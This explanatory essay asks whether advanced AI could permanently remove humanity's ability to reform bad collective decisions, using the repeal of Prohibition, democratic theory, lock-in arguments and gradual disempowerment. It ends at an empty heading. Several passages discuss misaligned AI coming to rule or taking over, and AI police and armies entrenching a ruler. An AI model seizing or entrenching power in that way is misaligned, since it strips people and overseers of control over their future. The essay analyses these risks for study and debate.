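# Advanced AI and humanity's long-run capacity for political reform

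## What does it mean for a society to be able to correct its decisions?

Every society makes decisions that bind all its members, such as laws, constitutions, taxes, wars, and rules about who may vote. Some of these decisions turn out badly, and much of political history consists of people undoing them. Legislatures repeal laws, voters remove governments, and occasionally a country replaces its constitution. Political theorists have long argued about which institutions make such corrections easier. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have suggested that advanced AI could take away societies' ability to correct their decisions, for centuries or permanently. Others have replied that it could make reform easier.

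Most of them have in mind artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, use the term for AI that can perform every task at least as well, and at least as cheaply, as any particular human. Such systems would not necessarily do what their owners want. An AI system is *aligned* if it has the goals its makers or users intend, and nobody yet knows how to ensure this for very capable systems. Those goals can still be bad, as with robot police perfectly loyal to a dictator. But a failure of alignment would probably not bring back ordinary politics either. If people keep building more capable systems without solving the alignment problem, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up ruling.

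A society's *capacity for reform* is its ability to correct bad collective decisions, including the decisions that replace them. This requires five things. Somebody has to notice that the decision was a mistake. People have to be able to say so in public. Those who want the change have to win whatever vote or struggle settles the matter. The new decision has to take effect in the courts and on the street as well as on paper. And it has to stay open to revision, since it may be wrong too. A society that cannot manage one of these is stuck with its original mistake or a later one, even if it can manage the other four.

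### How the United States undid Prohibition

From 1920 to 1933, the US Constitution banned making and selling alcoholic drinks. Prohibition, as the ban was known, had passed easily. Congress approved the Eighteenth Amendment in 1917 by 65 votes to 20 in the Senate and 282 to 128 in the House, and enough state legislatures ratified it within thirteen months. One reason, according to *Liquor Laws and Constitutional Conventions* (Davis 2008), was that many state legislatures gave rural "dry" districts far more seats than their population warranted. Repealing an amendment takes another amendment, which needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so a minority in the right places could have kept the ban indefinitely.

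Recognising that Prohibition was failing was easier than correcting it. President Hoover set up a commission in 1929 to find out why enforcement was going badly. Its report described illegal bars, bribed agents, and states that left the work to the federal government (fewer than half paid for any enforcement of their own), yet the commission opposed repeal. The evidence did not settle the matter until other people took it up. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-First Amendment and the End of Prohibition, Part 2* (2023), the report helped to build public support for the repeal it had rejected. Repeal societies campaigned openly, and rich former sympathisers of Prohibition, such as John D. Rockefeller Jr., announced that they had changed sides. If the government had been able to silence them, the commission's findings would have gone unused.

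The decision to repeal Prohibition was much closer than it looks from the final numbers. *Repealing National Prohibition* (Kyvig, 1979) gives a detailed account. Franklin Roosevelt and the Democrats won a landslide in November 1932 on a platform of repeal, and a month later the outgoing House voted 272 to 144 for a repeal amendment, six votes short of two-thirds. Of the 144 opponents, 81 were leaving Congress. A second attempt passed both houses in February 1933, but the states still had to ratify the amendment, and repeal campaigners had calculated that 132 state senators in thirteen states could block it. Congress therefore sent it to specially elected state conventions, which it had never done before. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress may have wanted to bypass the temperance lobby in the state legislatures.

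Repeal nearly ran into a practical obstacle because no federal or state law set out how to hold such a convention, and constitutional scholars disagreed about whether Congress or the states should set the rules. A private group, the Voluntary Committee of Lawyers, wrote a model bill and sent it to every legislature then in session. Forty-three states set up conventions and five never did. If thirteen had done nothing, repeal would have failed despite strong public support. According to EBSCO's *Twenty-first Amendment*, nearly 21 million people voted in the 37 states that held elections on the question in 1933, and 73 percent of them wanted repeal. Repeal took effect as soon as the last state needed ratified it, on 5 December. The Supreme Court held that the old amendment had lost all force, and courts had to dismiss the prosecutions still pending, according to the Congressional Research Service's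 *The Eighteenth Amendment and National Prohibition, Part 7*.

The new arrangement was also easier to revise, because it returned most control of liquor to the states, and a state could change its own liquor law without amending the national Constitution. A few states stayed dry or nearly dry until the middle of the century.

Prohibition was a fairly easy mistake to correct. Its harms were visible within a few years, and they fell on people who had votes, newspapers and money. A mistake whose victims cannot vote, or whose harm builds up over generations, would be harder to correct at every step.

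### Removing rulers and changing rules

Political theorists have mostly approached correction through elections. In *On the Theory of Democracy*, a 1987 article for the magazine Der Spiegel, the philosopher Karl Popper wrote that there are only two kinds of state, distinguished by whether people can get rid of their government without bloodshed. He thought philosophers since Plato had wasted their effort asking who should rule. In his view, it hardly matters who rules if the people can dismiss them, and a government that knows it can be dismissed has a reason to keep people content. For the same reason, he opposed proportional representation, arguing that a party can lose its majority and still govern through a coalition, so voters never deliver a clear verdict.

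The test does not explain why anyone would give up power peacefully. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), answers with a thought experiment in which a coin toss, repeated every term, decides who governs. The winners take the larger share of whatever there is to divide. In the short run, losers would do better by rebelling, and winners by refusing to toss again. Both may still keep to the rules if each side expects to gain more from carrying on than from fighting.

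In an invented example, the winner of each fair coin toss gets 70 percent of the wealth and the loser 30, and each term counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before. If one term's total is worth 1, having everything forever is worth 10. A party that has just lost can expect 4.8 if it waits, which is 0.3 now plus an average of half the total in each later term. If it rebels, with an even chance of taking everything and a fifth of the wealth destroyed in the fighting, it can expect 4, so it waits for the next toss. If the coin were rigged so that the party always lost, waiting would be worth only 3, and rebellion would be the better choice.

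The bargain therefore depends on losers having a real chance of winning later and winners having something to fear if they cheat. Przeworski thinks voting helps create that fear, because a vote count shows everybody roughly who would win a fight. He adds that vote counts stop showing this once warfare becomes professional and technical. He also says that Popper's test is not enough, since democracy lasts only under some conditions. In the data he had in the 1990s, poor democracies were short-lived, and democracies were more likely to fall when one party held more than two-thirds of the seats in the legislature.

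Another gap in Popper's test is that it concerns rulers and barely covers rules. American voters dismissed Hoover in November 1932, but Prohibition remained in the Constitution for nearly thirteen more months. The political scientists Jack Knight and James Johnson deal with rules more directly in *The Priority of Democracy* (2011). They accept that markets, courts or experts may handle many matters better than voting, but give democracy priority as the means of changing other institutions. Schwartzberg (2013), in *Democratic Legitimacy and Democracy's Priority*, summarises this job as letting citizens select, implement and maintain the institutions that make the everyday decisions. Cosma Shalizi, reviewing the argument, emphasises that markets and courts are especially bad at checking their own performance, so somebody outside them has to do it.

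Voters can correct a society's decisions without knowing which policy is best, as Goldstein and Salib point out in *Liberalism Forever*. They only need to recognize that things are going badly and vote out the people in charge. This is a sound reply to the complaint that voters are ignorant, but it depends heavily on voters recognizing that things are going badly. If they can't, or if they can't trace the trouble to anything the government did, they have no basis for voting it out.

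### Unable to change, or unwilling

A society may fail to change because its people want something different but cannot get it, perhaps because a ruler suppresses them or they are too scattered to act together. It may also fail to change because the people who could change it do not want to. From outside, the two cases can look the same for a thousand years.

Much of the disagreement over the term "lock-in" is about this difference. In *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's long-term future, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) worries that civilisation could survive but get locked into a terrible form. He defines lock-in as happening when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". This fits the suppressed population well. His categories, as summarised on the EA Forum, also include dystopias that most or all of the people living in them want. But "almost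 impossible to change" is an awkward description of a society that its people could change at any time but don't want to.

Finnveden and colleagues reject Ord's wording for roughly this reason. To say that change is impossible, one has to say for whom and what options they have, which is unclear when someone has created the beings in question to dislike certain changes. They instead define lock-in in terms of prediction. A feature of the future is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then, and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. The probabilities are those that a very well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours. Human extinction counts as lock-in on this definition. So would a wave of space settlement in which groups left in different directions and could never again coordinate. Each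 group might still be able to reform itself, so lock-in of one feature need not end reform everywhere.

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks their definition of "lock-in" is the best available but still finds the term awkward. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he writes that the term suggests a state nobody can leave, whereas a central worry is rulers who could change course but never will. It also suggests that things stand still. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its form of government might change a great deal afterwards, yet which country had come to dominate could still matter enormously. And because nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable", there is no sharp line between lock-in and lesser kinds of influence. He prefers the term *persistent path-dependence*, which means effects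 that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good we should expect its future to be.

An imaginary society shows how much the choice of definition matters. Its ruler has designed the population to love the regime. MacAskill considers this more likely than the usual picture of a dictatorship whose people secretly hate it, because a ruler who knows that nobody will ever rebel has no need to watch them. Suppose this society also holds honest elections. It passes Popper's test, since voters could peacefully remove the ruler at any election. On Ord's wording the case is unclear. On the prediction-based definition the regime is plainly locked in, and it also fits MacAskill's description, at least if it makes the future predictably better or worse. The society fails at the first step of correction because nobody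 in it can see a mistake.

The other society has argued about its values for centuries, listens to critics, and now rarely changes its mind. Ord's wording excludes it because change remains possible. The prediction-based definition groups it with the engineered population, which Finnveden and colleagues concede is a drawback. MacAskill's first condition helps somewhat. If any society that thought hard enough would have reached the same views, the outcome was not an accident of history and so is not path-dependent. But if the conclusions depended on where the debate started, the problem remains.

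A more useful test of a society's capacity for reform is how it would respond to a good new argument against its current arrangements. The reflective society would consider the argument and might act on it, while the engineered one would do neither, so its stability is no evidence that it got anything right.

### Why some rules should be hard to change

In a letter to James Madison of September 1789, Thomas Jefferson came close to arguing that a society keeps its capacity for reform by making as few decisions permanent as possible. He wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it and take its fruits during their lives but cannot bind those who come after. Using mortality tables, he calculated that half of the people aged 21 or over at any given moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He concluded that every debt, law and constitution should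 expire after 19 years, because a majority of those who made it would be dead by then.

Jefferson argued that later generations' power to repeal laws is no substitute for having laws expire automatically, because repeal has to overcome unequal representation, factions, bribery and all the checks on new legislation. The repeal of Prohibition supports his point about these obstacles, although under his proposed 19-year limit the Eighteenth Amendment, ratified in 1919, would have lasted until 1938, about five years longer than it did.

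Madison, in his reply of February 1790, admired Jefferson's idea but doubted that it was practical. He argued that a constitution that expired on a known date would lose the respect that comes with age. It would stir up factions as the date approached, and might leave the country with no government at all. Property rights would depend on each renewal. He added that some debts, such as those incurred to repel an invasion, benefit people not yet born, who can fairly help to pay them. Madison preferred to infer consent where people do not object, though he granted that this also has dangers. He still liked Jefferson's principle as a "salutary curb" on what the living impose on their successors.

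Madison's point about the gap between constitutions matters most here. Under Jefferson's rule, the right to vote would expire every 19 years along with everything else, and whoever held power on that day could decline to renew it. *Entrenching* the right to vote (making it harder to change than ordinary law) removes one option from later generations but protects their access to nearly all the others. Finnveden and colleagues make the same argument about the very long run. They suggest that it may be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection, and that some stability may be needed to stop bad values from becoming permanent. But the methods that would keep a fair voting system in place could keep almost anything else in place too.

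Even a rule that protects a society's ability to correct its decisions can go out of date. A rule about who may vote may work well when all voters are human but badly if AIs can vote, since Goldstein and Salib warn that AI voters could be copied easily. The society would then have to revise the protective rule itself. Past societies made changes that large under several pressures: rulers' dependence on their citizens, resistance, lawbreaking, people changing their minds, the competence to run things another way, and rivalry with other societies.

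## If humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI, can it fix the rest later?

Americans could repeal Prohibition partly because the mistake had left their voters, courts and legislatures still able to act. Some writers on humanity's long-term future similarly hope that if people survive the arrival of advanced AI, they can repair their other mistakes afterwards.

The argument for fixing the rest later is that humanity can reverse any error except extinction, because after any other error there are still people left to undo it. Those who come later will know more than people do today about science, about how their institutions work and perhaps about ethics, and they will be able and willing to act on what they know. Survival therefore comes first, and most decisions about what kind of society to build can wait.

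Rozendal's *Extinction risk reduction has little option value* (2019) criticises the argument and traces it to two philosophers. Nick Bostrom wrote in 2013 that people who are deeply unsure of their ultimate aims should see "a great option value" in preserving their ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. In 2014 MacAskill pointed out that humanity can still choose to die out later if it survives, but has no choices left once it is extinct.

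Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), an essay on strategy for the effective altruism movement, gives the example of a white cloth. Its owner can dye it black at any time, but making it white again is much harder, so an owner who is unsure about the colour has a reason to wait. That reason disappears if the owner already knows which colour is best or would learn nothing by waiting.

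Ord's *The Precipice* has a fuller version of the plan. *What is existential security*, a collection of the relevant passages with commentary, gives its three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low", then holds a long reflection on its values, and only after that sets about achieving its potential. Ord is not claiming that staying alive is enough, because the existential risks he wants to reduce include an unrecoverable collapse or dystopia as well as extinction. If "surviving" includes avoiding every permanent dystopia, the remaining mistakes are fixable more or less by definition, and the hard part is avoiding those dystopias. If it only means staying alive, the claim that people can fix the rest is a prediction that could be wrong.

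### Would people in a bad future correct it?

The prediction depends most on people later being able and willing to act. In an invented example, humanity survives and has a 70 percent chance of a good future, worth 100, and a 30 percent chance of a bad one, worth minus 100. If nobody ever corrects a bad future, the expected value of surviving is 70 minus 30, or 40. If correcting a bad future raises its value to 0 and people manage this 80 percent of the time, the expected loss shrinks from 30 to 6 and the expected value rises by 24 points to 64. If they manage it only 10 percent of the time, the expected value rises by just 3 points to 43. Surviving is better than extinction, counted as 0, in all three cases.

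Critics of the argument think the low figure is closer to the truth where it matters. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, consider one very large decision that humanity might leave to its descendants, whether to settle space. To call it off for moral reasons, the descendants would need to be more than slightly wiser than people today. They would need good enough values, a good enough understanding of what settlement would be like, and enough unselfishness to give up the profits. They would also have to coordinate well enough that no group went ahead anyway.

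People who met all these conditions would probably have settled space reasonably well anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm to come from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI, and those agents would not use the option. Rozendal sorts futures by whether people are able to change course and whether they are motivated to. A population controlled by a robot police force lacks the ability, while one that its ruler has designed to love the regime lacks the motivation. Only people with both can use the option, and they are the least likely to be living in a terrible future.

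Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the point with made-up numbers. They suppose that the future's controllers are equally likely to be good or indifferent, and that the correct morality is equally likely to focus on preventing suffering or to also value creating happiness. Without the option to hold back, settling space under good controllers is worth minus 10 on the suffering-focused morality and 100 on the other. Under indifferent controllers, it is worth minus 100 and minus 5 respectively. The option to hold back only raises the minus 10 to 0. If the four cases are equally likely, that adds 2.5 to the expected value. Raising all three negative values to 0 would add 28.75, so the option provides less than a tenth of that gain.

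The objection is much weaker for ordinary mistakes. The United States of the 1920s was not a dystopia, and a society that has adopted a bad tax or a badly drafted treaty on AI may be able to change it. Later generations may correct most of their errors, but the number they correct is a poor guide to how much harm they avoid. Suppose the 30 percent chance of a bad future is made up of a 25 percent chance of a mildly bad one, worth minus 20, and a 5 percent chance of a terrible one, worth minus 500. The expected loss is still 30. If people correct 90 percent of the mild cases and 5 percent of the terrible ones, they correct about three-quarters of bad futures overall. The expected value rises only from 40 to about 46, because most of the loss comes from the terrible futures, which they rarely correct.

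Option value still has some worth. Lukas Gloor, in a passage reproduced in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, grants that it makes preventing extinction "quite a bit" more important, partly because later people may discover considerations that nobody has thought of yet. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that a lot depends on what one is unsure about. Someone who trusts future people but does not know which moral view is right should happily leave the question to them, but deferring gains nothing if one doubts that they will care about morality.

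### Do other effects wash out?

People who expect later generations to fix things also need not assume that those generations will be wise. The effects of anything short of extinction may fade over long enough periods, even if nobody tries to correct them. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). It concerns effects that people can predict. A chance meeting today may well change who is alive in a thousand years, but nobody can know whether it will make the world better or worse by then.

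Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of many decisions fade over time, but they argue that some options now open to society are exceptions because of *persistent states*, conditions that the world, once in them, can expect to stay in for an extremely long time. If the world may soon settle into either of two such states, and one is much better than the other, then anything that changes the odds between them has effects that do not fade quickly. Extinction is the most obvious persistent state. Another would begin if an authoritarian country built superintelligent AI well ahead of its rivals and used it to dominate the world. Its leader could crush rebellions with AI police, rule out coups with an AI army, and eventually hand power to an AI that shared his goals. This scenario assumes that such an AI could keep its goals fixed, which is a separate technical question.

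Almost everything about past societies has changed, but MacAskill, in his essay for Forethought, thinks this is weaker evidence than it seems that future societies will keep changing. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but still settles in one slot. Past rulers died, could not determine what their successors would value, and kept facing new inventions and foreign rivals. If advanced technology removed these causes of change, we could learn little from past changes about what came next.

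He also questions whether extinction deserves special status. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. Even if all life on Earth ended, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe at around 50 percent. Preventing human extinction would then mainly affect who lives here rather than whether anyone does. Thinking this is good for the very long run requires believing that the replacements would not be much better than humanity.

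The same goes for an AI takeover. A misaligned AI that killed everybody would probably go on to build its own civilisation, so anyone who objects to this on long-run grounds is judging one lasting civilisation to be worse than another. If they can make that judgement, it is hard to see why they couldn't also compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) adds that anyone who believes the effects of everything except extinction fade over time should try only to keep some civilisation of human origin going, and an AI civilisation would count. They would therefore have no long-run reason to work on alignment, which was the highest priority on Ord's own list.

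This is a good argument against people who want to prevent an AI takeover but are indifferent to everything else. It is less effective against someone who thinks human societies would all be far more like each other than like an AI civilisation. MacAskill answers that futures under human control probably differ enormously in value too.

He roughly estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the future now had an even chance of being excellent or worthless, losing a third of the variance would move the odds to about 79–21, one way or the other. MacAskill and Assadi likewise consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. These are personal judgements, and a reader could reasonably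 halve them. Even then, a plan to survive first and fix everything else later would need to explain how to deal with what is settled in the meantime.

### How ten years in power could become thirty

Leaders could make their rule permanent in stages, without having the technology to do so at the outset. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for ten years. They use those years to make another twenty very likely, and then use the twenty to secure forty. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. The leaders' control can also expand, from holding office at first to fixing particular laws later.

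If the first stage lasts ten years and each later stage is twice as long as the one before, ten stages last 10,230 years. If the leaders have a 90 percent chance of completing each stage, they have about a 35 percent chance of completing all ten. If the risk stays at 10 percent per stage, they would eventually lose power. But if the risk halves at each stage, to 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, they have about an 81 percent chance of never losing it.

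Rulers have always had a motive to do this, and MacAskill cites the purges of Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot as evidence that they try. These cases are also evidence that they often fail. Hitler's regime fell eleven years after he crushed his rivals within the Nazi party in 1934, and Pol Pot's lasted less than four years. But both fell to foreign armies, which a world government would not face.

Timing is a problem for the argument that humanity can fix the rest later. MacAskill thinks the point of no return could come well before anyone has the means to make their rule permanent, and that it may already be possible to start on the path to permanent rule. The early steps might also look sensible. If AI made it easy to design biological weapons, a government could have good reasons for widespread surveillance, and citizens might accept it, expecting to end it once the danger had passed. By then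 the government might have used the surveillance to prevent them from ending it.

### The arithmetic of repeated risk

The same arithmetic applies to a society that wants to stay open as to a ruler who wants to stay in power. Suppose that each year the society has a 0.1 percent chance of falling into a permanent lock-in. The chance that it is still open after a century is 0.999^100, or about 90 percent. After 1,000 years it is about 37 percent, and after 5,000 years it is below 1 percent. Lock-in is therefore unlikely within a single lifetime but nearly certain over the periods these writers consider.

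*Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* makes the same point about social movements. If a movement keeps getting the chance to do something hard to reverse, such as allying itself with a political party, and the probability that it does so never drops below some minimum, even a very low one, it will almost certainly do it eventually.

The result is very different if the risk keeps falling. Suppose the yearly chance of lock-in starts at 0.1 percent and halves every century. The first century contributes a risk of roughly 10 percent, the second 5 percent, and the third 2.5 percent, and the total never goes above about 20 percent, however many centuries are added. The society has about an 82 percent chance of staying open indefinitely. Ord makes a similar calculation for existential risk as a whole. At a constant 1 percent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average,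 but if the risk started at 1 percent and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be just over 90 percent.

The risk has to fall quickly as well as continually. If the yearly risk were 0.1 percent in the first century, then a half, a third and a quarter of that in the next three centuries, and so on, it would shrink forever, but the sum of the yearly risks would still grow without limit. The chance of remaining open would drop to 37 percent after about 1.2 million years and keep falling towards zero. But a constant risk is tolerable if it is small enough. *What is existential security* gives the example of a yearly risk of 1 in 100 trillion, which adds up to only about 1 percent over a trillion years.

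Ord gives two reasons to expect existential risk to fall. Some work done once, such as building institutions that watch for dangers, reduces risk for many centuries. The number of dangerous technologies to invent may also be limited, so new threats would eventually stop appearing. The second reason is less reassuring when the threat is lock-in, because new inventions have often weakened those in power, and rulers of a society with nothing left to invent would no longer face that risk.

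### What the optimist has to show

These calculations assume that a lock-in is permanent. An optimist can fairly reply that no political system has been permanent so far. Suppose instead that an open society has a 0.1 percent chance each year of closing, and that a closed one has a 1 percent chance each year of reopening. Over the long run, society would be open about 91 percent of the time (the reopening rate divided by the sum of the two rates). If the yearly chance of reopening were only 0.01 percent, society would be open about 9 percent of the time.

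The optimist therefore has to show that closed societies will keep reopening much more often than open ones close. Failing that, the chance of permanent closure has to be tiny, or fall fast enough that the cumulative chance stays small. A record of repealed laws would not establish any of this, because most of the expected loss comes from the worst futures, where reopening is hardest.

An optimist's best defence is that preventing catastrophe already covers most of what the critics are worried about. The dispute is usually over *Maxipok*, Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. One reader commenting on *Against Maxipok*, an EA Forum post that summarises MacAskill and Assadi's paper, suggests that most lock-ins with predictable long-run harm would leave the future less than a tenth as good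 as it could have been. That would make them existential catastrophes, so preventing them is already part of Maxipok. Another reader points out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or procedures to make permanent. This is a large practical advantage of focusing on survival. Doing so also leaves the choice of institutions to later people who may know better, and avoids the risk that a campaign to settle them now would fix today's mistakes in place.

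This defence is convincing about the very worst lock-ins, but it gives up the claim that survival is enough, and it leaves out lock-ins that do moderate damage forever. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 percent to zero, but would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5 percent less valuable from then on. They split the effect of any such decision into two parts: the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the value of the future without the decision, and the change in the value of a future that avoids catastrophe, multiplied by the new chance of getting one. If a good future is worth 100, the government gains 1 point by preventing extinction and loses 5 by making the future worse, so it does more harm than good, even though following Maxipok would mean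 creating it.

An optimist would say that later generations could remove the authoritarian parts once the danger had passed. Assuming any success came early enough that the lost years hardly mattered, the expected loss would be 5 points times their chance of failure. The government would then be worth having only if their chance of success were above 80 percent, and they would have to attempt the reform while living under its authoritarian controls.

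## Would governments still need the people they govern?

Citizens who want to remove a government's authoritarian powers have a better chance if the government needs something from them. Governments have always needed people's work, taxes and military service. People who can withhold these have some influence over their rulers even without a vote, and where they do vote, rulers have a reason to respect the result. If AI could do the work, generate the revenue and fight the wars, people would have much less to withhold.

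*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how governments could stop needing the people they govern. The title refers to people's loss of influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in all three. This could happen without anyone seizing power, even if each AI system did exactly what its user asked.

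They think that states' dependence on their citizens may do more than elections to explain why states serve them. A state that needs skilled workers has to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Tax offices rely on most people paying without resistance. Even a dictator needs human guards, and the officials and judges who apply every law can use their discretion.

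AI could weaken governments' dependence on the people they govern in several ways at once. If AI did most of the work, governments would get most of their revenue from AI profits and would gain less from having an educated population. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse orders out of sympathy for the public, as people recruited from it might. AI systems might also draft and interpret the law, leaving fewer officials to exercise judgement and producing rules too complicated for anyone to use without AI.

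Governments would have good reasons to make these changes anyway. Rival states would be making them, the systems would be cheaper than civil servants, and an AI official would not take bribes or build a power base. At first the results might look excellent, with less crime, better services and regular elections. But politicians would increasingly rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what the existing ones meant, and they could ignore voters with fewer consequences. In the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the state comes to treat human decisions as a source of error or a security risk, and people struggle to keep basic freedoms.

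Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a *rentier state*, one that lives mainly on outside income such as oil sales. A rentier state can leave its citizens largely untaxed, which gives them less reason to take part in politics, and can use its income to keep the elite and the army loyal. Because of this comparison, they also doubt that redistribution would solve the problem. People who lost their wages and lived on state payments would lose their economic leverage over the state, which would gain leverage over them.

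This argument better explains how ordinary citizens could lose their influence than how everyone could. Presidents and the owners of AI companies would still have formal control of the systems and strong reasons to keep it. If their AI were aligned, rule by a small group would be a more likely result. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho concentrates on this possibility and asks who would control the people who control the AI. He describes an unlikely but very bad scenario in which elites no longer depend on other people's labour and so have an incentive to undo twentieth-century reforms such as public education. Most citizens would have much the same problem whether an AI or a few hundred people made the decisions they could not change.

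### Did rulers share power because they needed people?

The argument depends on the historical claim that governments became responsive because they needed their citizens. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews research on why democracies arose and lasted, and asks why anyone in power would agree to share it. The review concentrates on cases where rulers started or helped the change and leaves out revolutions.

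Some of the better evidence that governments extend political rights when they need their people comes from mass armies. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, and leaders found it easier to raise large armies when they extended political rights at the same time. Wars also required higher taxes, and people asked for the vote in return. The timing fits the theory well, but wars can also lead to reform in other ways, such as by discrediting the government that lost.

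Democracy correlates even more strongly with economic development, but researchers disagree about which causes which. One explanation is that growth reduced inequality, so the rich had less to fear from poor people voting for redistribution. Wealth also became easier to move abroad, which limited how heavily any government could tax it. Oil reserves cannot be moved, and this may be one reason why the Gulf states have stayed authoritarian while growing rich. On this account, elites accepted democracy because they had less to lose from it, whether or not they needed anybody's labour.

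The case that employers wanted an educated workforce, and accepted democracy along with it, is weaker. Von Knebel cites evidence that spending on education helps regional economies, but this doesn't show that schooling led anyone to extend the vote. He also points out that the benefits took decades to appear and were widely spread, so a single factory owner had little reason to pay for schooling.

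The theory that rulers gave in to democracy once ordinary people had guns has the least support. Across countries, there is little correlation between gun ownership and democracy. Libya had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, and rebels still needed NATO air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. Defenders of the theory reply that citizens need not be able to win, as long as rulers would lose a lot by suppressing them.

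Von Knebel concludes that fear of being overthrown was probably not the main cause of democracy. Figures on gun ownership are not enough to support this, because strikes and riots can also frighten a government. He cites research finding that elites in Britain, France, Sweden and Germany extended the vote to prevent unrest. His analysis also leaves out revolutions, the cases where rulers had most to fear.

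Von Knebel then looks at why democracies lasted. One study found that income per person rises by about 20 percent after a country becomes democratic. A study of 132 countries over 37 years found that autocracies innovate less, but other studies found no link. Democracies have won an unusually large share of their wars, though perhaps because they choose them more carefully. Their last advantage is that they handle information well, which Soviet planners did badly. Von Knebel thinks this is the advantage AI is most likely to remove, because it would let a central government process far more information than any ministry could.

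He admits that democracy is young and the samples are small. The evidence reasonably supports the idea that governments' need for soldiers helped people win the vote. There is less evidence on whether people would lose the vote once that need had gone. Britain and the United States both ended conscription decades ago and remained democracies, though their governments still needed workers and taxpayers. No country has yet had a government that needed no soldiers, workers or taxpayers, so the effect on democracy is untested.

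### How many people does a leader have to please?

*Selectorate theory*, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in 2003, makes this more precise. As Goldstein and Salib explain, the *selectorate* is everyone with a role in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition* is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy with majority rule, the coalition is just over half of a large selectorate. An autocrat may have an equally large selectorate on paper but need the support of only a handful of people.

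Suppose a leader has a budget of 100. He can divide it among his essential supporters as private favours, or spend it on a public good, such as clean water, that is worth 1 to each person in the country. If he has 10 essential supporters, he can give each of them 10, and they will prefer the favours. If he has 1,000, he can give each only 0.1, and they will prefer the water. The two options are equally attractive at 100 supporters. Above that number, even a leader who does not care about the public will provide clean water, because it is the better way to keep his job.

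The size of the selectorate matters too. If a leader picks his 10 supporters from a million eligible people, each knows that he could easily replace them, so he may be able to keep them loyal for much less than 10.

Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why this logic would fail in the far future, since leaders would still have to win elections. But the model takes the size of the coalition as given, and automation could change it without any change to electoral law. In a country of 1,000 voters, a leader who lost an election and wanted to stay would not need 501 votes, but he would need the soldiers, police, judges and tax collectors required to keep him in power to go along with him.

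If a leader needs the cooperation of 200 people, he can offer each at most 0.5. Each would get 1 from the public good that a properly elected government would provide, so they do better by refusing. If AI has cut the number he needs to 20, he can offer each of them 5, and they do better by accepting. All 1,000 people still have a constitutional right to vote, but the coalition he needs to hold power has shrunk from 501 to 20.

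The number of supporters a leader would need depends on how many people it takes to run the AI. If thousands of engineers, chip suppliers and power station workers had to cooperate, the leader would be replacing one large group of supporters with another. The number would fall sharply only if AI systems could do most of the work of running and repairing themselves, and if they obeyed the leader when he broke the law.

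### Is taxing AI like selling oil?

Goldstein and Salib think Kulveit and colleagues have misapplied the theory of rentier states. They cite the economist Hazem Beblawi, whose 1987 account is about *external* rents, meaning income that does not come from the country's own production. Beblawi says explicitly that even a large internal rent is not enough to make a state a rentier state. His theory also requires that only a small part of the population be involved in collecting the money. In a typical Gulf oil state, the government owns the oil, sells it abroad and needs few citizens to do so.

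If private citizens owned a country's AI systems and the government taxed the profits, the government would depend on those citizens for revenue. It would lose revenue if they refused to pay or shut down production, just as it does when workers strike today. Goldstein and Salib think it makes little difference that the tax falls on capital instead of wages.

They also expect voters to respond long before anybody starves. If AI displaced most workers, most of the electorate would demand redistribution, not just a small poor minority. The payments would let people keep buying things, so companies would still have to produce what humans want, even if AI did the work. Some recipients would buy shares in AI, which would spread ownership and make the government dependent on more people.

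Narrow ownership might not matter much either. If one private company owned all the AI, a majority could vote to tax, regulate or expropriate it. This might slow growth, but Goldstein and Salib argue that the arrangement would be stable as long as a small minority of voters produced most of the wealth. Their example is Norway, which has large, partly nationalised oil wealth. They argue that its government has remained responsive because it needs both democratic consent and private companies' help to extract the oil.

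Finally, they doubt that human labour would necessarily lose its value. If the computing power needed to do a clerk's daily work could earn $500 in another use, an employer would rather pay a human clerk up to $500 to do that work. Wages could therefore rise as AI became more productive. They would fall if AI had no more valuable uses, or if AI and people were competing for the same scarce land and energy. If wages stayed high, citizens would still have their labour to withhold, and much of the worry that governments would stop needing them would disappear.

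### What would enforce the vote?

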